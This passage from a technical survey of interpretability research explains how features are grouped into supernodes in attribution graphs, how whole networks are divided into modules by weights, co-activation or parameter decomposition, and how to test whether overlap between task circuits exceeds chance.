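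Researchers set k by hand, using 64 for capitals and 20 for the pills prompt, and a different k would give different supernodes. Each neuron also goes into exactly one cluster, even if it fits poorly. Ameisen and colleagues expected a feature's group to depend on the prompt, but ADAG averages over prompts before clustering. If a neuron helps recall a state on some prompts and suppresses wrong answers on others, ADAG blends the two roles and gives the neuron a single label.

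### Same description

Patel and colleagues ask how far researchers can get with a much simpler method. They describe each feature in words and let a language model, GPT-5 mini, sort the descriptions. Each description comes from five texts on which the feature is active and the tokens that it most promotes and suppresses. The sorting has three phases:

1. The language model reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, names supernodes and assigns features to them.
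2. It reads the remaining features in batches of 50. It can add each one to an existing supernode, start a new one or leave the feature ungrouped.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent supernodes, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

In every phase, the language model also receives the original prompt and the three most likely next tokens, so it can tailor the groups to that prompt. For the Dallas prompt, it might merge several southern states into one supernode but keep Texas separate. Annotating a graph with 40 to 80 features costs about five cents, and annotating one with about 585 features costs around 60 cents.

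The researchers compared their supernodes with the annotators' groups in 15 reference graphs from circuit-tracer. For each supernode, a language model wrote a summary from the descriptions of its members. In the feature test, another model had to pick the one feature description out of ten that belonged to a member. In the text test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate a member.

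| Groups | Feature test | Text test | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | not reported |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | |

The higher feature scores are weak evidence that the language model groups better than people. It sorted the features by their descriptions, and the feature test measures whether those descriptions belong together. The test also took its wrong options from the ungrouped features in the same graph. People had grouped only about 34 features per graph, which probably left many relevant ones among the wrong options. When the language model processed every feature, it left out mostly those it treated as irrelevant, which are easier to reject. On the text test, which depends less on the descriptions,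 people and the language model scored nearly the same. Both tests measure whether a summary fits its group, so two very different lists of members could score equally well.

A second experiment used 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature but the language model failed to group it, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such feature. Doubling these supernodes made the right answer more likely and setting them to zero made it less likely, including on questions that the model originally got wrong. This suggests that the groups contain features that affect the answer, at least in a circuit whose steps have obvious names.

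The method has more trouble with arithmetic, where Patel and colleagues found that the labels were too coarse to show the known structure of addition circuits. This fits Ameisen's experience, because features for "6 + 9" and "sum ending in 5" can be active on largely the same texts. The method also uses only text, so it ignores each feature's layer, token position and connections to other features. An AI agent that runs experiments before it clusters components could use this evidence.

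Annotating a graph takes few enough resources that the method can be used to search for circuits nobody had thought to study. The researchers annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, used another language model to choose ten for review, and judged two interesting. In one, Gemma-2 2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river.

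### Same response to designed prompts

The texts in a large corpus that most activate a feature may have little to do with the prompt under study. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) instead observe each feature on a few purpose-written prompts. For the Dallas prompt, these probes include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".

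Birardi and Paulo label one feature in their graph "Say (capital)" because, across the probes, it activates most strongly on "is", "the" or "as", always shortly before the word "capital". In the original prompt it is active on "is", so from that prompt alone it looks like a detector for that word.

Their method summarises the responses of each feature and applies fixed rules in this order:

1. If a feature has the same peak token on at least 80% of the probes and no other peak on the probes where it is active, it is a *dictionary* feature for that token.
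2. If it peaks mainly on function words such as "is" or "the" and lies in layer 7 or later, it is a *say-X* feature. Its name comes from the nearest content word within seven tokens.
3. If its activity is spread widely over the prompt, it is a *relationship* feature.
4. If it peaks mainly on content words or lies in one of the earliest layers, it is usually a *concept* feature.
5. The method leaves out everything else.

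Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Anyone can trace an assignment to the rule that produced it, which isn't possible with a language model's judgement. But Birardi and Paulo tuned the rules on pilot circuits and didn't test how much the groups change with the thresholds.

They tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer. To turn an answer about Indiana into one about Minnesota, they suppressed the features labelled as related to Indiana and amplified those related to Minnesota. A swap succeeded if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer. To rule out the possibility that any intervention of the same size would work, they repeated each swap with random features from outside the relevant supernodes, matching the number of features in each layer.

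| Questions | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A second control used the graph's most influential features, regardless of their labels, with total influence matched to that of the labelled groups. It succeeded on only 4.2% of the state pairs, so high influence alone doesn't explain the result either.

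For every pair, Birardi and Paulo searched for a strength that worked and counted the best of seven combinations of city, state and capital features. They did the same for the random features, so the comparison is fair, but a single swap with fixed settings would succeed less often. In three of the four domains, the random features weakened the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but did not produce the intended new answer. Weakening the old answer is therefore poor evidence that a group has the right label.

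These controls show that the labeled features relate to the right concept, but they give less support to the boundaries between groups. For example, "Texas" and "Say (Texas)" both concern the state, and swapping out all the features related to Texas would have the same effect if the two groups were a single supernode.

The Dallas graph allows a rough comparison between probe prompting and human annotation. Probe prompting placed 458 features in eight supernodes, while the annotators had pinned 21 features, most of them in five supernodes. Swaps from each of the 49 other states to Texas succeeded 40 times with the automatic target groups, 38 times with the human ones and never with random features. The source groups were automatic in both cases because no human annotations existed for the other states. The similar success rates are a good result for automation, but they also suggest that the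 annotators had found most of what mattered in far fewer features.

### Where the three methods disagree

Each method has its own definition of "the same role".

| | ADAG | Language-model annotation | Probe prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features belong together if they have | the same causes and effects on the studied prompts | equivalent descriptions, given the prompt | the same type of response and the same name |
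| Number of groups | set by hand | chosen by the language model | follows from the rules and names |
| Features that fit nowhere | still get a group | can stay ungrouped | are left out |

The definitions can group the "synergy" feature differently. Human annotators put it with Michael Jordan because of its role on that prompt. ADAG would probably do the same, since his name activates the feature there and the feature helps promote "basketball". Patel's language model would read a description based on the texts where the feature is most active. If these are mostly about synergy, the model would probably leave the feature out of the Jordan group. With probe prompting, the result depends on the probes. If they mention Jordan and never synergy, the feature peaks on his name each time and is grouped with the other Jordan features.

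These methods would group a feature that responds to "Texas" but suppresses "Austin" in different ways. ADAG's similarity score separates it from features that promote "Austin". Probe prompting groups features only by when they are active, so it would put both kinds in the "Texas" supernode. The language model might do either, because it is given the tokens a feature suppresses but may give more weight to the shared topic.

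ADAG's definition seems best for steering a model, because a group whose members push in opposite directions partly cancels itself out. Descriptions take little effort to produce and may be enough for a quick overview of what a circuit is about. Probe prompting works best when the researcher already knows which concepts to vary. All three methods start from circuits for chosen prompts, so none can divide a whole network without a task.

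The published results don't establish which definition is best. The papers use different tests, and Birardi and Paulo compared their groups with random and highly influential features but not with groups from another clustering method. Their swap test would work for any of the three definitions. A useful additional control would be to exchange members between supernodes while keeping each group's size and layers the same. This would test the boundaries between related groups as well as the choice of features.

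## Dividing a whole network into modules without choosing a task

Researchers have divided whole networks into modules using three kinds of link between components. Studies from around 2021 grouped neurons that had strong weights between them. Work on sparse features has grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts. Parameter decomposition, which dates from 2025, splits the weights into small pieces and links pieces that the network needs at the same time.

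### Strong connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned networks into graphs. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight between two neurons. They judged a division into groups by its *normalised cut*, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ W(X, rest) / vol(X)

The sum runs over the groups. W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group X, and vol(X) is the sum of the edge weights at each member, so an edge inside the group counts twice. Lower values mean better-separated groups.

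Suppose a network's edges have a total weight of 10, with 4 inside each of two groups and 2 between them. Each group has a volume of 10, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Splitting off a single neuron whose edges have a total weight of 1 would cut less weight, but the n-cut would be 1/1 + 1/19, or about 1.05. Dividing by volume therefore discourages lopsided splits.

Finding the best division takes too long for large graphs, so the researchers approximated it with spectral clustering into 12 groups. Assigning neurons to 12 equal groups at random would give an n-cut of about 11, because 11/12 of each group's weight would leave it. Untrained fully connected networks scored 10.2 to 10.4, because spectral clustering finds slightly better groups even in random weights. The researchers therefore compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

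Among small image classifiers, fully connected networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons) were typically more clusterable than their shuffled copies. A mid-sized convolutional network usually wasn't, unless its training combined dropout with pruning (deleting most of the weights). But six large image classifiers trained by other groups were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

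Shuffling all the weights of a pruned network also changes which neurons are connected. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) adds a stricter comparison that shuffles only the nonzero weights, which keeps the connections in place. The trained networks were still more clusterable than the shuffled networks, so both the pattern of connections and the strengths of the remaining weights contributed to their clusterability.

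Filan's team tested whether the groups reflect separate computations by training networks on pairs of images placed side by side. In one version, both images belonged to the same class. In the other, the network had to add two independent class numbers, which it could do by processing each half separately. Networks trained on the second version were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, but their n-cuts were no lower. This weakly supports the idea that independent computations produce modules.

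The *modularity score*, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced for networks of all kinds in 2004, puts the comparison with chance into the formula:

Q = Σ [ w(X) / m − (vol(X) / 2m)² ]

Here w(X) is the weight of the edges inside group X, and m is the total edge weight. The squared term is the share of the weight expected inside the group under random rewiring, which cuts every edge in half and joins the loose ends at random. The rewiring keeps each neuron's total weight but ignores the groups. In the example above, 80% of the weight lies inside groups and random rewiring would put 50% there, so Q is 0.3.

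Random rewiring is a poor null model for a layered network because it can connect two neurons in the same layer, which the architecture forbids. Shuffling weights within layers avoids this. A positive Q isn't enough to show that a network is modular. Searching over many divisions will find one with a positive score even in a random graph, so the rewired networks have to go through the same search for comparison.

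Neither score uses data, so a low n-cut doesn't show what a group does. Weights are also harder to use in transformers because features interfere with each other.

### Joint activation

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and counted two features as occurring together if both were active somewhere in the same block. They then turned the counts into similarities and applied spectral clustering.

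The choice of similarity measure matters for common features. Suppose two unrelated features are each active in 80 of 100 blocks. By chance they will be active together in about 64 blocks, and at least one will be active in 96, so their Jaccard index is 0.67. The phi coefficient corrects for this:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁ₓ n₀ₓ nₓ₁ nₓ₀)

The subscripts show whether each feature is active (1), inactive (0) or either (x), so n₁₀ is the number of blocks with only the first feature active. For these two features the numerator is 64 × 4 − 16 × 16 = 0, so φ is 0.

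With two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English features split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The researchers called the clusters *lobes* because features in the same cluster also tended to point in similar directions in activation space, much as parts of the brain with the same function tend to be close together.

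They tested this in two ways. First, they clustered the features again by direction alone and measured how well the two sets of clusters agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than with randomly permuted labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and it beat the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relation is, because with thousands of features even a weak relation can be many standard deviations from zero. They also don't show that the model has two or three modules, since spectral clustering returns as many clusters as the researcher requests. Two features can be active in the same block because the document is about mathematics, even if neither affects the other and they don't serve the same computation. The lobes are best understood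 as features grouped by subject matter.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) discusses groups of features that vary together continuously and form a geometric object. Recording only whether each feature is on or off in a 256-token block would miss most of that structure, because it leaves out how strongly each feature is active and at which token.

### Parameters needed together

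Parameter decomposition aims to split a network's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few pieces needed on any one input. The first method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), gave every piece as many parameters as the whole network, so 100 pieces took 100 times the memory. Users also had to specify in advance how many pieces each input uses.

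Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made this cheaper by splitting each weight matrix W into *subcomponents*:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input (v) and writes one direction to its output (u). There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. For every input, a small trained function gives each subcomponent a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1. The method, SPD, then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number:

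mask ~ Uniform(g, 1)

A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may be removed wholly, partly or not at all. Training keeps the output of the masked network close to the original's and penalises high values of g. A subcomponent can therefore get a low g only if removing it in many combinations with others leaves the output close to the original's.

Researchers usually test a circuit by removing all the unneeded parts at once. Random masks are a stricter test. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so an ordinary circuit test could miss them. Removing only one shifts the logit by 3, so SPD has to treat both as important.

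The researchers tested SPD on five toy models whose mechanisms they knew, including models with features in superposition and models that spread a computation over several layers. SPD recovered the mechanisms in all five, including two models that APD had struggled with. However, a mechanism can consist of several subcomponents, and the researchers grouped these by hand, which they could do because they knew the right answer.

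*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token after it. Five of the six decomposed matrices used one subcomponent each. The sixth used 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. The paper also decomposed GPT-2 small, but only on two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. This gave 96 active subcomponents, and suppressing a few in the first MLP block made the model much less likely to predict the right sport. Because the decomposition used only two sentences, the result is closer to a circuit for two facts than to a division of the whole network.

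*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the largest that any of these papers decomposed on general text. It splits the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these at each token position. Many of the attention subcomponents span several heads, which suggests that a head is not always a natural unit.

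The VPD method adds masks that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. It also penalises subcomponents that are needed often, because some had come to serve two unrelated functions. Keeping only subcomponents with nonzero importance raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition is informative, but it loses a good deal of the model's ability.

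Subcomponents marked as unneeded can still matter in unusual combinations. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps to find the most harmful masks, but 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue against aiming for full robustness, because inactive parts of a network have small effects, but they think a much better result is possible.

To get modules, the researchers still have to cluster the subcomponents. VPD's procedure looks for the shortest description of which groups are needed at each position. Merging two subcomponents that always occur together shortens the description because one name replaces two, but merging two that rarely occur together lengthens it because both are included when the network needs only one. The procedure considers only subcomponents needed at the same token position, so it can separate the parts of an attention mechanism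 that act at different positions. The researchers didn't tune the procedure carefully and rarely used the clusters, because single subcomponents were already fairly interpretable. The 2026 results are therefore better evidence about individual subcomponents than about the modules they form.

### Modules that don't line up with neurons

Clustering neurons can fail even when a network's functions are separate, because those functions may be spread over the same neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) test for this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. Their method starts from two chosen functions, so it doesn't divide a whole network, but it is relevant to whether neurons are the right units to cluster.

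Two functions can be separate even when both depend on the same neurons. For example, if two neurons have activations (3, 1), a function A that uses their sum has the value 4, and a function B that uses the first minus the second has the value 2. Setting the first neuron to zero damages both functions, changing A to 1 and B to −1. But changing the activations to (1, −1) sets A to zero and leaves B at 2.

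Saha and colleagues multiply the activations h by a matrix Q and split the result into a part for A, a part for B and a remainder. They allow three kinds of Q:

- **Unit-level modularity.** Q only reorders neurons, so each function must have its own.
- **Orthogonal modularity.** Q may rotate the activation space, which is enough for the example above.
- **Linear modularity.** Q may be any invertible matrix within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space. This can separate functions whose directions aren't at right angles.

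They tested recurrent neural networks, which process an input step by step, by ablating one part at every step and measuring accuracy on both tasks. Their score is the *double dissociation index*:

DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)

Here, s is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own part is ablated, and c is the drop when the other task's part is ablated. If the two values of s are 0.6 and 0.5 and the two values of c are 0.1 and 0.05, the index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

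The first two rows below compare two tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Softplus and tanh are the functions the networks apply to each neuron's input.

| Network and tasks | Unit | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, opposite direction and stronger stimulus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, opposite direction and stronger stimulus | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
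| Tanh, judging motion and judging colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

The tanh networks look non-modular if only single neurons count, but ablating the right directions damages one task much more than the other.

The evidence for larger models is weaker because it comes from retrieval, not ablation. In Swin-Base, an image classifier, the researchers looked for separate parts that represent content and artistic style. Using each part, they counted how many of an image's nearest neighbours shared its style. The count was 1.1 times as high for the style part as for the content part when Q could only reorder neurons, 7.2 times as high with rotations and 16.1 times as high with general linear maps. Syntax and meaning also separated in language models, where rotations did nearly as well as general linear maps.

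Retrieval shows that information is present in a part, but not that the model uses it. In the recurrent networks, for example, a single direction predicted the motion signal well, with an R² of 0.77, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Linear maps also have an advantage in retrieval because they can stretch the directions that carry style, changing which images count as neighbours.

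A looser transformation makes modularity easier to find. Every reordering is an orthogonal map and every orthogonal map is invertible, so the best possible score can only stay the same or rise as the transformation loosens. The training procedure also favors higher linear scores, because it starts each linear search from an orthogonal solution and keeps the best version found. The linear score in the first row is slightly lower only because the procedure uses an approximate score to choose that version. A higher index at the linear level is therefore evidence of modularity only if the same freedom doesn't also raise the index elsewhere.

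Saha and colleagues ran several controls for this. On the motion and colour tasks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled targets. The shuffled-target control is more informative because it repeats the search. But shuffling leaves no real structure for the search to find, so this control can't rule out that a linear map would separate any two things the activations happen to encode.

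Pairs of tasks that share a computation are a better test of that possibility. When one task was the other with an added delay, or with an added cue about which input to use, the index never exceeded 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. In the image classifier, the method also failed to separate a digit's exact content from its category, which is the correct result because the content determines the category. These failures suggest that the linear maps don't create modules arbitrarily. Running the same search on an untrained image classifier would test how much of the separation comes from training.

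### One neuron with two functions

Suppose neuron N helps close brackets in code and continue names in prose. The weights between N and other bracket neurons add up to 6, and those between N and other name neurons add up to 4.

| Approach | What it records about N |
|---|---|
| Hard partition | N belongs to the bracket group |
| Overlapping communities | N belongs to both groups |
| Graded membership | N belongs 0.6 to brackets and 0.4 to names |
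| Parameter decomposition | Some subcomponents that involve N are needed on code, others on prose |

In a *hard partition*, every component belongs to exactly one module. Normalised cut, the modularity score and the lobes all use hard partitions, which makes the modules easy to count and compare. But the partition hides N's work on names, and if N's connections to the name group grew from 4 to 7, N could move to that group even though it still did both jobs. Two modules from one hard partition also share no components, so their Jaccard index is always 0 and can't show whether the network shares components between functions.

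*Overlapping communities* let a neuron belong to more than one group. One way to find them is to cluster the edges instead of the neurons, so that N belongs to every group that contains one of its edges. This records both of N's functions, but a single weak edge could place N in a group as firmly as many strong ones unless the researcher sets a cut-off.

*Graded membership* gives N a number for each group, so it needs no cut-off, but the numbers can be hard to interpret. Equal membership in two groups could mean that N contributes to both functions on every input, or that it handles brackets in half of the texts and names in the other half. Causal importance can distinguish these cases because it has a separate value for each input, but it measures whether a subcomponent is necessary, not how its work is divided between groups.

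Whether modules overlap also depends on the unit being grouped. VPD's clustering is a hard partition of subcomponents, with each one in a single group. But a neuron's weights are spread over many subcomponents, so neuron N can still take part in both the bracket module and the name module.

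## Measuring overlap between circuits and judging whether it exceeds chance

Modules in a hard partition never share components, but researchers find circuits one task at a time, so two circuits can share any number of components. Whether a Jaccard index of 0.5 is high depends on how much unrelated groups would overlap by chance, which can be anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

### What two random groups share

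Suppose a network has N components and two circuits have a and b members. If the second circuit were a random draw from the network, the probability that exactly k of its members are also in the first would be

P(k) = C(a, k) · C(N − a, b − k) / C(N, b)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The top counts the draws that take k members from the first circuit and the rest from outside it, and the bottom counts all possible draws. This is the *hypergeometric distribution*, which also underlies the enrichment tests that ask whether findings concentrate in a group. Each of the b members has a probability of a/N of being in the first circuit, so

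expected overlap = a · b / N

Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 234 components (26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads). Two random groups of 23 would share about 2.3 members on average (23 × 23 / 234), for an index of about 0.05. The chance of their sharing seven or more is below 1%, so an index of 0.5 would look like very strong evidence of a common mechanism.

But suppose each group consists of 22 MLP blocks and one head. The calculation then has to treat the two types separately:

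expected overlap = 22 · 22 / 26 + 1 · 1 / 208 ≈ 18.6

The index for 18.6 shared members is about 0.68. It can't fall below 0.64, because any two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 have at least 18 in common. Under a null model that ignores component type, this overlap would appear to exceed chance, but it only reflects that both groups consist mostly of MLP blocks and there are few of those to choose from.

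These numbers are close to those of real circuits. The table applies both formulas to the circuits that Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG for six tasks. The last column is their result, averaged over pairs of tasks. The two chance columns are illustrative calculations from their rounded circuit sizes.

| Model | Average circuit | Shared by chance, ignoring type | Shared by chance, same types | Shared in the experiment |
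|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 23 of 234 | 2.3 | 18 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58 of 700 | 4.9 | 16 | 30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98 of 1,188 | 8.1 | 33 | 59 |

Component type accounts for nearly all of the overlap in Gemma and a little over half in the other two models.

Layer can also affect how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random sets of 10 heads from Gemma's 208 would share about 0.5 heads on average. If the discovery method picked heads only from the last five layers, which contain 40 heads, the average would be 2.5. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the circuit's heads removes this effect, but it also removes a possible finding, since two tasks may both use late layers for a good reason. The null model should therefore match on layer when the claim is that two tasks use the same particular heads, but not when the claim is only that they use the same part of the network.

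### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are *consistent*, meaning that the same components recur from prompt to prompt, and *specific*, meaning that a circuit matters more for its own task than for others. Their tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object (CopyColors), and the easy and challenge versions of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters, and found the circuits with 1,000 prompts per task and tested them on 200 others.

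Their measure of consistency is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that the task's consensus circuit covers. For specificity, they ablated each circuit and measured the drop in accuracy:

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

where Δ(A, B) is the drop on task A after ablating the circuit for task B. A gap of zero means that a task suffers no more from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. The results below are for circuits made from the top 10% of components on each prompt, with a consensus threshold of 50%.

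| Unit | Method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Li and Subramani conclude that heads and MLP blocks are too coarse to isolate what is special about a task, and that neurons are too fine to describe the task in general. The pattern held when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

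The consistency figures also need to be compared with chance, which is very different for the two units. If every prompt's circuit contained one head and a random 22 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks, each block would appear in about 85% of the circuits. All 26 would pass the 50% threshold, and the consensus circuit would cover about 96% of each prompt's circuit. Gemma 2 2B's consistency of 91 to 100% is therefore not evidence of a stable mechanism. A neuron would almost never appear in half of 1,000 random lists that each contain 10% of the neurons, so chance consistency for neurons is about zero, and their 3.9%, though low, is well above it.

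Another result suggests that consistency alone means little, because a model can use the same components from prompt to prompt without being able to do the task. Li and Subramani measured consistency over the training of OLMo-2-1B, a model with public checkpoints. Consistency was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, although the model's accuracy on addition, ARC and CopyColors was close to chance for most of training.

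Specificity gaps can also be misleading when ablation damages the whole model. Setting 20 or more of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks to zero probably breaks it for any task, so accuracy collapses whichever circuit researchers ablate, and the gap is close to zero even if the circuits differ in important ways. The RelP results fit this explanation. In the two Gemma models, RelP's circuits contain at most half of the MLP blocks, and its gaps were about 13 points, compared with about 1 point for EAP-IG. In the other three models, RelP's gaps were also close to zero.

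The same problem affects the test of whether a circuit matters. The researchers compared each circuit with random components outside it, matched for number and type. But Gemma 2 2B's addition circuit contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, leaving two for the control, and Llama-3.2-3B's contains all 28, leaving none. No properly matched control exists in these cases, so the EAP-IG circuits may look more important than they are. For RelP's Gemma circuits, where a matched control is possible, ablating the circuit removed only about 10% more of the original accuracy than ablating the control did.

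### Shared and exclusive parts

Two overlapping circuits could still be specific to their tasks if the components they don't share perform the computation specific to each task. To test this, Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared components and those exclusive to each task, then ablated each set separately. They used only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit.

Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating a task's exclusive part generally harmed other tasks at least as much as that task, and it had little effect for Boolean expressions, IOI and CopyColors. Ablating addition's exclusive part, however, removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

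The researchers suggest that the exclusive components are either noise from the scoring method or relevant parts that can't support the task on their own. The shared part consists mostly of MLP blocks, and ablating a whole block removes far more of the network than ablating a head, which complicates the comparison. The addition result doesn't have this problem because it compares the effects of one set of components on different tasks.

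The researchers repeated their tests on sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. The features were about as specific as neurons, and their average consistency was 17%, compared with 9% for neurons. Ablating the 256 features shared by most IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. The shared features seem to represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change with the prompt. This helps explain why fine-grained circuits are inconsistent. A model could use the same procedure every time and still have inconsistent feature circuits, because "Mary" and "John" involve different features.

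The choice of method affected overlap more than the choice of task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task averaged only 0.23. Part of this gap again comes from component type, because EAP-IG selects many more MLP blocks than RelP in some models. Still, a researcher who compared a published EAP-IG circuit for one task with a RelP circuit for another could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

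### Formal and functional language

Other researchers have asked whether circuits for the same broad ability overlap more than circuits for different abilities. In people, the brain regions that process language seem largely separate from those used for mathematics or for reasoning about other minds. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looks for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Its formal tasks concern the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. Its functional tasks require more than that, such as tracking which object is in which box or recalling a capital city.

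Each task's circuit was the smallest set of edges found with EAP-IG that had a faithfulness of at least 85%. If formal language had its own region, formal circuits would overlap strongly with one another and hardly at all with functional ones. The median overlap index was 0.15 between formal circuits, 0.11 between functional circuits and 0.11 between the two kinds. Grouping the tasks by their overlaps did not separate formal tasks from functional ones either.

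Almost all of these overlaps were significantly larger than the hypergeometric distribution predicts for random sets of edges. This is a weak test, because two random circuits that each contain 1 to 3% of the edges would have an overlap index of only around 0.01. Every MLP block also appeared in every circuit, and connections between MLP blocks made up the vast majority of the edges common to all tasks, so a null model that preserved the types of edges in each circuit would predict more overlap.

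Hanna and colleagues report that removing this "MLP backbone" shrank the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median index only from 0.11 to 0.10. If edges common to all circuits had made up half of every circuit, every pair would have had an index of at least 1/3 before the removal. The team may have removed a broader set of edges, such as all those between the shared components, so it is hard to tell how much of the overlap the backbone explains.

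*Cross-task faithfulness*, the faithfulness of one task's circuit on another task, separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. Its median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between tasks of different types, depending on which type the circuit came from. When the researchers grouped the tasks by this measure, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. The division was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or of single coordinates of their outputs.

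Edge overlap and cross-task faithfulness can disagree because circuits that share few edges may still share the ones that contribute most to performance. Hanna and colleagues therefore regard cross-task faithfulness as a valid measure of similar mechanisms. However, most of the faithfulness values are so low that even the circuits for related tasks usually fail on each other's prompts. This supports the view that formal tasks are similar, but not that they share a single mechanism that could perform all of them.

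### Pairs of tasks are not independent

The 45 pairwise overlaps among ten tasks are not independent, because each task appears in nine pairs. If one task's circuit is unusually large or badly estimated, all nine of its overlaps shift together. An ordinary significance test on the 45 values assumes independence, so it would count that one circuit's effect as nine pieces of evidence.

Permuting the task labels avoids this:

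1. Compute the average overlap between tasks in the same domain, minus the average between tasks in different domains.
2. Shuffle the domain labels among the tasks, keeping the number of tasks in each domain and all the overlaps the same.
3. Compute the difference again, and repeat many times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

When tasks are shuffled between domains, a badly estimated circuit keeps all its unusual overlaps, so the test accounts for the dependence between them. With few tasks, however, the test can't produce a small p-value. Six tasks can be divided into two domains of three in only 10 ways, so p can't be lower than 0.1. Ten tasks can be divided into two domains of five in 126 ways, which gives a minimum of about 0.008.

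In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used this test on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a network in the human brain. They studied six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they took the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest positive attribution scores, measured at the last token of the prompt.

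Tasks in the same domain had an average overlap index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. None of the 10,000 permutations gave a difference that large. Clustering the tasks by overlap largely recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Ablation gave an even larger contrast. Ablating the neurons found on one task reduced accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by an average of 25.9%, but on tasks in other domains by only 2.5%. Language was the most separate domain and social reasoning the least. Ablating social reasoning neurons reduced accuracy by 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it, a difference that was not significant.

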